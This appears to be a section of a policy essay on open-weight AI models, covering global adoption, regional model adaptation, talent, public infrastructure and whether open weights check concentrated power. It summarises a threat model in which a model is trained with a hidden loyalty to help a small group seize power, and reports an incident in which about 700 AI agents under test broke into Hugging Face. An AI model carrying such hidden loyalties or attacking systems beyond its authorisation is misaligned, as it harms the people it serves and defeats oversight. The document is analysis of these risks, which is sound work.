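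0.14 × 14.1% ≈ 2% of working-age people

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to its open licence, its free chatbot and promotion by partners such as Huawei and telecom companies. American services also face restrictions in several of these countries. ClickOrlando (2026) adds that DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Most of these reasons don't depend on open weights, since a free app that comes with the phone would be just as convenient if the weights were private.

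Someone in Addis Ababa who uses DeepSeek's app sends every question to the company's servers and depends on DeepSeek much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI. The open weights help that user mainly if DeepSeek raises its prices or leaves the market, because another host can then offer the same model. To run or adapt the model locally, Ethiopia would also need hardware and people who know how to use it. Nobody seems to have published a count of self-hosting by country.

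Better support for local languages is another reason AI use can grow without local specialists. Twelve of the fifteen countries where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, including Thailand, Laos and Cambodia, and Microsoft cites this support as one cause. Its main example is Japanese, in which GPT-3.5 scored about 50% on a general knowledge test and GPT-4o scored about 80%. Both models are closed, and OpenAI decided which languages to improve. With open weights, others can improve a model's performance in a language its developer has neglected.

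### A Southeast Asian model on borrowed weights

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Earlier versions started from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of text from the region.

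The computing was cheap by the standards of the field. For an earlier version with 8 billion parameters, the team used 64 data-centre GPUs for about six days:

64 × 24 × 6 ≈ 9,200 GPU-hours, or about $18,000 at $2 per hour

Singapore had set aside S$70 million for its national language-model programme, so nearly all of it must go to other things, such as staff, data and experiments. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of the Qwen-based version take up 16 gigabytes, and AI Singapore says the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. On release, the model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters in a test of the region's languages, though AI Singapore had developed the test.

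A school in Laos or Indonesia can use the adapted model without hiring anyone with the skills to adapt it. But the team that adapted it works in one of the two countries with the most AI authors and inventors per head.

South Korea has chosen a more expensive approach. It named five companies, including LG AI Research and SK Telecom, to build competitive domestic models under its Sovereign AI Initiative, which began in mid-2025. Hugging Face reports that three Korean models were trending on its site at the same time in February 2026.

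### Whether talent follows compute and pay

Publishing weights would do little for other countries if skilled people simply moved to wherever the chips and salaries are best. The continuing flow of researchers into the United States and the concentration of infrastructure work in two countries both suggest that they do. DeepSeek's success, however, shows that a strong team can form outside the United States. Of its contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States didn't make them more likely to remain there. The second finding is weak because only 13 had stayed five years or more. DeepSeek also runs a large cluster of its own, so these researchers kept access to hardware when they went home, and its success doesn't show that a strong team can form without compute.

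Open projects do spread some skill. vLLM and SGLang both began with students of the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. According to Ant Ling, 194 people have worked on both projects, and the main contributors now include engineers at Red Hat for vLLM, and at LinkedIn, Oracle, xAI and the Chinese company Skywork for SGLang. When a maintainer reviews a newcomer's code, the newcomer gets some of the correction that laser builders once got by visiting a working laboratory. Contributors can also test their code on rented GPUs in another country. However, most of the organizations on Ant Ling's list are companies that can pay engineers for this work and give them the hardware they need.

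Of the developers in Ant's survey whose location is known, 8% are in India and 6% are in Germany, but India makes a smaller share of the contributions. Joining an open project is probably much easier than getting the time and hardware to do a large part of its work.

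## Open weights as a check on concentrated power

People often defend open weights on political grounds. If only a few companies and governments can use advanced AI, nobody else may be able to restrain them, so other people should have it too. The argument has three premises:

1. A small group could use advanced AI to gain or keep power unlawfully.
2. Other people could resist if they had comparable AI systems.
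3. Open weights give them such systems.

If all of these are true, publishing weights makes an unlawful seizure of power harder.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check. Leaders could make the systems loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread as the army and government adopted the model. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

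Open weights mainly help against exclusive access. They don't stop a military robot from obeying one person. They could also spread a hidden loyalty, because a parliament that adopts an open model also adopts whatever its developer trained into it. Outsiders can test the weights for hidden loyalties, but they usually can't inspect the training data, where the evidence might be. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without disclosed data more often than fully open-source ones.

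Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. That would also prevent exclusive access, without requiring developers to give everyone the weights.

### Whether equal access favours the defender

Whether people can use comparable systems to resist an attack depends on the kind of attack. Someone defending a computer network can use the same model as the attacker to look for weaknesses first. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) relies on this argument. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by early August, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

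Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells closed models, though the biological example doesn't depend on that interest.

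A good model could help people resist some parts of a coup but not others. A newspaper could use one to examine forged evidence, and a ministry could use one to protect its network, but neither could use it to stop a column of armed drones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the wider distribution of power among the benefits of openness, but adds that such benefits don't settle whether a developer should release a particular model.

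### From weights to comparable systems

The argument that open weights check concentrated power assumes that they give people comparable systems. Whether they do depends on complementary assets, such as chips, software, test data and skill.

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this objection in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", published in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that openness leaves control with the few companies that own the computing power, the data and the main development frameworks. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, repeated the point in a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, adding that these companies also control distribution networks and have the power to set technical standards. She accepts that open models are useful, for example for keeping confidential data in-house, but objects to the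 expectation that they will also break up the industry's concentration. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a developer who publishes only the weights has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it".

The objection is weakest for frameworks. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites PyTorch as a platform whose owners can shape everyone's default designs and benchmarks. But PyTorch is free, Meta transferred it to a foundation in 2022, and AMD, Huawei and Google support it on their own chips. Meta may still influence what PyTorch's developers work on, but it can't easily stop a holder of open weights from using the software.

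Computing power is a much bigger obstacle, and so is the money to buy it. Mozilla's figures, quoted by Tech Policy Press, suggest that open models do about a third of the work but earn only 4% of the money. If both shares cover the same market, the revenue per unit of work, compared with closed models, is

(4 ÷ 33) ÷ (96 ÷ 67) ≈ 1/12

This is partly good news, because it means open models are cheap to use. But it also means closed developers collect nearly all the revenue that could pay for the next generation of chips and staff.

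Some prominent defenders of openness agree that open weights aren't enough. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a company which controls access to the best models can start to see itself as their governor, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". He proposes a research commons with computing power and talent on the scale of a leading laboratory. The open letter also asks the US government to widen access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests.

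Many of the letter's signatories would profit from this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers, and NVIDIA sells the chips. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that NVIDIA benefits when many organizations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Teece's theory also predicts that if the model is free, the owners of scarce complementary assets can keep more of the profit. The letter's arguments may still be right, but some of its signatories would gain power from open weights.

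### Useful, independent or equal

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what open weights have to achieve. A system may be useful to its holder, make its holder independent of any supplier who could cut off access, or make its holder equal to a stronger rival. Signal, for example, uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them. The model is useful, and it makes users independent because it runs on their phones. They don't need to match a rival's system to blur a face.

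A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a holder of open weights can be independent of the leading AI companies without being their equal. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the attackers were AI agents it was testing. To understand the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days and sent no stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

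GLM-5.2 was useful, and no provider could block Hugging Face from using it, but it didn't make Hugging Face equal to OpenAI. In AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI also had far more computing power, and METR later reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. A weaker model was enough for Hugging Face because it was studying logs of what the agents had done. Keeping them out might have required a model and computing power closer to OpenAI's. Hugging Face also had the machines and engineers to run a large model at short notice, which most organizations don't have.

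A supplier can also lose the right to provide a model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, so customers who had built their work on the models lost access even if the order did not cover them.

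How much independence open weights provide depends on who runs them:

| Arrangement | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|
| Closed model | the developer, or a government that gives it orders |
| Open model on a host | the host, but another host can offer the same model |
| Open model on rented GPUs | the cloud company |
| Open model on the holder's own machines | nobody remotely, but the holder still has to buy chips and wait for newer models |

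People who run open models on their own machines still have to obey the law. Stanford HAI reports that the US administration was considering whether to extend its scrutiny to Chinese open models, which include most of the best open models. Developers can also stop publishing their weights. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, worries that without open models to hold prices down, a few companies could charge far more for work that customers depend on. Weights already published would still run, but they would fall further behind with every closed release.

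Customers who can switch to an open model are harder to overcharge, even if that model is worse. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls this ability to leave a "credible right to exit". Small customers who leave a closed service usually move to a company that hosts open models, because running a large model on a mostly idle private machine can cost more than the closed service. So keeping prices down requires several competing hosts as well as open weights.

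None of this makes a holder of open weights equal to a determined rival. Amodei points out that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models wouldn't reveal that model or give anyone else an equal one.

### Who gains from a better open harness

Free harnesses might seem to help weaker holders most, since strong ones can afford to build their own. But strong holders can download the free ones too. Suppose a strong holder's system scores *S* and a weak holder's scores *W*, and a new open harness adds *g*ₛ to the first score and *g*w to the second. The new gap is

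(*S* + *g*ₛ) − (*W* + *g*w) = (*S* − *W*) − (*g*w − *g*ₛ)

The gap shrinks only if *g*w is larger than *g*ₛ. This can happen if the strong holder already has an equally good harness, so that *g*ₛ is zero. That is plausible for coding, where the free OpenCode does about as well as Claude Code with two open models. A free harness of that quality mostly gives weaker holders something the leading laboratories already had.

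The holder of a stronger model may also gain less from a better harness because the model needs less help. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, switching from Pi to OpenCode cut the gap between Kimi K3 and the weaker Inkling from 11.9 points to 6.1, though K3 had little room to improve. On the harder GAIA questions, if failed requests are left out, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much stronger Opus 4.7 gained about equally from the best harness, so the gap between them would hardly change. A better harness may bring holders of weaker models closer on routine work, but not on the difficult work that matters most in a contest for power.

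Scores also leave out the number of agents each side can run. Suppose a weak holder can run 48 agents at once and a strong one 48,000, and a new harness raises the success rate of both from 40% to 50%:

weak holder: 19 → 24 successful tasks

strong holder: 19,200 → 24,000 successful tasks

The strong holder still completes 1,000 times as many tasks, and its lead has grown by about 4,800 tasks. The larger lead matters in a race to find weaknesses in a network, but it matters much less to a journalist who needs to check one set of documents and simply benefits from the better harness.

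Linux, the free operating system, followed a similar pattern. Idah observes in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook made the largest fortunes from it because they no longer had to pay for proprietary systems. Linux also made millions of small businesses more capable, though not equal to Google, by letting them try out ideas before they had the revenue for an expensive licence.

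### What public bodies could supply

Public bodies could provide the missing assets if they are expensive for one small holder but cheap to share. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public infrastructure because only a few organizations can currently pay for computing power, post-training, deployment and oversight.

Shared serving would probably help the most people. With the $36.96-an-hour machine that serves 48 K3 sessions, a public service for 1,000 simultaneous sessions would need 21 machines:

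21 × $36.96 × 24 × 365 ≈ $6.8 million per year

Staff would cost extra, and a small buyer would pay more for the hardware. Many national governments could still afford this, and the service could use idle hours for tests or post-training. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project that started in 2025, already offers free access to the Swiss model Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. But it has relied on donated GPU time, and a hospital or a court would need a more dependable supply. The US government's NAIRR pilot, supported partly by companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft, allocates computing time to research projects, so it can't replace a permanent service.

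Public money can also pay for training. An international group of volunteers trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in 2022, using a computing grant worth about €3 million. The grant covered training but not serving the model to the public. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, far more than any single GPU of the time could hold.

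Verified builds would be much cheaper. A public laboratory could package the weights, engine and chat template, compare the package's answers with the developer's, and sign it so that users can tell whether anyone has changed it. Moonshot's full check of a host takes about $480 of GPU time. Checking ten models after each of twelve updates a year would cost

10 × 12 × $480 = $57,600

The engineers who track down the faults would cost several times as much. This service seems the least developed, and for now users mostly rely on the model's developer or volunteers.

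Governments have done more about testing. AISI publishes Inspect, a free program that anyone can use to evaluate an open model. Outsiders can't run AISI's private tasks themselves, but a public body could publish some tasks and run the private ones on request.

Trained staff take the longest to supply. AI Singapore runs an apprenticeship in which people learn by building AI systems for real organizations. Such programmes can pass on skills that aren't in manuals, but they train few people at a time, and AI companies can hire the graduates away.

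Public provision has a weakness as protection against a coup, because the people attempting it may control the government. A president who can order Anthropic to withhold a model could also order a national computing service to close, or have its staff read the opposition's queries. Having one ministry run everything would shift some of citizens' dependence from companies to that ministry. To avoid this, universities, courts, regional governments and other countries would have to run separate services, each with its own machines and engineers. After the break-in, Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it, and that advice applies to these institutions too.
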